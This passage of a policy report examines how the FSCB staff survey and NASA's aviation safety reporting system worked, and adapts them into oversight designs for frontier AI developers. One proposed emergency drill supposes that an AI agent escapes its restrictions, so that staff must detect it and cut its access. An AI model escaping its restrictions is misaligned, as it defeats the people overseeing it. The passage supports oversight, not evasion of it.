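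The Financial Services Culture Board's guide to its survey data says that most firms invited all their staff, and a few large ones invited a random sample. This gave managers little chance to survey only contented departments. Staff answered on an outside website that did not ask for their names. They rated 36 statements, presented mostly in random order, on a five-point scale. Nine of the statements were negative, such as "I see people in my organisation turn a blind eye to inappropriate behaviour".

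The FSCB converted the answers to scores from 0 to 100 and reversed the scale for negative statements. Someone who ticked "strongly agree" for all 36 statements would therefore average 75, not 100. The FSCB deleted responses like this, along with suspected duplicates. It also weighted each department by its number of staff. Two departments of the same size would therefore usually count equally, even if 200 people replied from the contented one and only 50 from the unhappy one.

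These precautions are much better than letting a company run its own survey, but they would not catch a careful employee who agreed with every positive statement and disagreed with every negative one. Response rates were also low, between 34% and 42% each year.

The FSCB gave each firm's results to that firm's board. It published industry averages and made the spread of scores available without naming firms. Comparisons between firms required at least seven firms at first, and at least five from 2020. Results for a demographic group required at least ten responses.

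The FSCB won its members' trust partly by keeping information about individual firms secret. One interviewee in *Understanding Best Practice in Industry Self-Regulation* (Beunza and Rahanjam, 2023) said the organisation had to convince firms it would not publish league tables. It also kept its distance from the regulator. Interviewees praised the survey highly, but there were only 15, all connected with the FSCB or its members, and the FSCB had arranged the interviews. One interviewee mentioned that Beunza had trained the FSCB's staff.

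The survey results are better evidence that staff were fairly candid. In 2018 and 2019, about a quarter of those who had wanted to raise a concern in the past year had not done so. The main reasons they gave were fear that it would be held against them and doubt that anything would happen. Agreement that senior leaders "mean what they say" rose from 62% in 2016 to 73% in 2022, but scores on customer service hardly improved after 2017. If managers had coached staff to be positive, both scores would probably have risen.

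Some of the change in leadership scores may not be real improvement. Barclays and Citi stopped taking part after 2019, and the industry average gave more weight to firms with more staff. Losing a large bank with poor scores would have raised the average even if nothing had changed at the remaining firms.

The FSCB's early analysis found that firms with better scores tended to have fewer customer complaints and a lower risk of financial trouble. Initial work with the Bank of England suggested the same, but the FSCB warned that its own analysis covered few firms. The survey also had low stakes, so the link might have weakened if the scores had been public.

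In January 2023 the Financial Services Culture Board (2023) announced that it would close. It was still solvent, but was not confident that its income would last the year. It did not say in its statement whether members had left because of cost, their results or a loss of interest. Its work with the Bank of England also ended.

Another voluntary British body, the Lending Standards Board, announced its closure in 2025 after the largest high street banks withdrew. According to Credit Connect's *Lending Standards Board announces closure* (2025), the banks said a newer rule from the financial regulator protected customers well enough.

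A firm can leave a voluntary survey with private results, and the public will not know whether it had something to hide. A law could require AI developers to take part in an outside survey while keeping their individual scores private. They could no longer leave, but a company whose board ignored a bad result would still face little pressure to improve. INPO's confidential grades put more pressure on companies because executives of other companies and an insurer see them.

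### Protected reporting in aviation

Surveys can show that people are afraid to report problems, but a safety organisation also needs the reports themselves. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System gets reports by protecting the people who send them.

The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and barely missed the ridge. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that this airline warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear about it.

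The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates and can punish pilots, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The airline pilots' union argued that the FAA could not be the one to receive reports, so the space agency NASA took over in April 1976. In the first three months, NASA received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 warnings about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976). It had responses to 108 of these warnings, and action was under way on 70.

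The separate recipient may not explain all of the increase from no reports to more than a thousand. AOPA says that a senior FAA official also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported.

NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports. It returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt and keeps no copy. The FAA has agreed not to ask for anything that would identify the people involved. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), reports of crimes and accidents are exceptions, and NASA passes them on with the names attached.

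The receipt matters because the FAA may learn of the same event from somebody else. It can then still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was accidental;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the past five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

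A pilot who accidentally descends below an assigned altitude therefore has a good reason to report it, even if nobody seems to have noticed. The immunity covers many ordinary mistakes like this one, but not deliberate violations or recklessness.

Some people may report mainly to protect themselves or to present their conduct favourably. But AOPA says about 42% of reports involve no violation. Some reports lead to practical changes. After pilots complained of blinding glare from mirrors at a solar power plant in California, NASA's system issued an alert and the mirrors were eventually repositioned.

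By the end of 2023, the system had received about 2.07 million reports. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* shows that annual reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the industry, and were back to 106,087 in 2023. Neither change is good evidence of how safely people were flying, so the number of reports should not be treated as a safety score.

The FAA warns against using the reports to measure trends. Nobody investigates most of them, and people differ in how much they know about the system and how willing they are to use it. Ranking airlines by their number of reports would distort the counts further, because managers would discourage reports or pad the count, depending on which improved their rank. The system is useful because a single report can reveal a hazard, even if nobody else reports it.

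The FAA is still extending this kind of protection. In October 2026 it issued an order that shields certain safety information shared by industry groups (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

### Designs for a frontier AI developer

An AI developer could use versions of all these designs. The table gives one workable version of each.

| Design | Who collects the data | Who sees it | What follows from a bad result | Easiest way to defeat it |
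|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey paired with its response rate | An outside body that invites all staff | The company's board and staff, with anonymous industry figures for the public | The board replies to staff in writing, and the outside body returns to interview people | Make staff afraid to answer honestly |
| Emergency drills paired with participation | The developer, with outsiders watching some drills | The regulator and the public | More drills and more observers | Choose easy scenarios |
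| Incident records checked against agent logs | The developer, with an auditor chosen by the regulator | The regulator, with a summary for the public | Heavy penalties for false or missing records, but none for a high honest count | Delete logs or never keep them |
| Practices drawn by lot from a published list | A rating organisation | The public | A lower grade | Refuse to take part |
| Protected reports | A body separate from the employer and the regulator | Other developers and the public, without names | A warning to whoever can fix the problem | Discourage staff from using it |

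The drills would need a task that staff can clearly pass or fail. For example, the people on duty might have to recognise that an AI agent has escaped its restrictions, tell the right managers and cut off the agent's access within an hour. These steps resemble the three tasks in a nuclear drill. The developer would measure the success rate and the share of on-duty staff who have taken part. Outsiders should choose some of the scenarios and dates, because a company could otherwise rehearse the same easy emergency until everyone passed.

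Aviation's immunity would not transfer directly to AI. A pilot fears losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to suspend. An AI engineer usually needs no licence and is more likely to fear dismissal, so a regulator's promise would help only if it also restrained the employer. The whistleblower laws in California and Illinois do restrain employers, but many near misses worth reporting would not be serious enough to qualify for protection.

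Hiding identities is also harder in a small industry. The United States has many pilots, but only a few companies train the most capable AI models. A report that mentions an unusual capability or a recent launch could identify the company, and perhaps the team. The recipient might have to delay publication or combine several reports, which would make the warnings slower and less detailed.

Anonymous survey results have the same problem. If five developers took part and a public body released the highest and lowest scores, the companies with those scores would recognise them. The top company would be tempted to announce its score, and the others would then face pressure to reveal theirs. Within a few years the private survey could become a public ranking, unless companies had agreed in advance not to advertise their results.

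The designs can also undermine each other if information collected for one is used for another. Staff would probably stop sending protected reports if the rating organisation could use them to lower their employer's grade. They might answer the survey less honestly if a poor score led to a fine. An auditor can safely use agent logs and incident records to catch false figures, but should not have access to individual survey answers or the names of people who sent protected reports.
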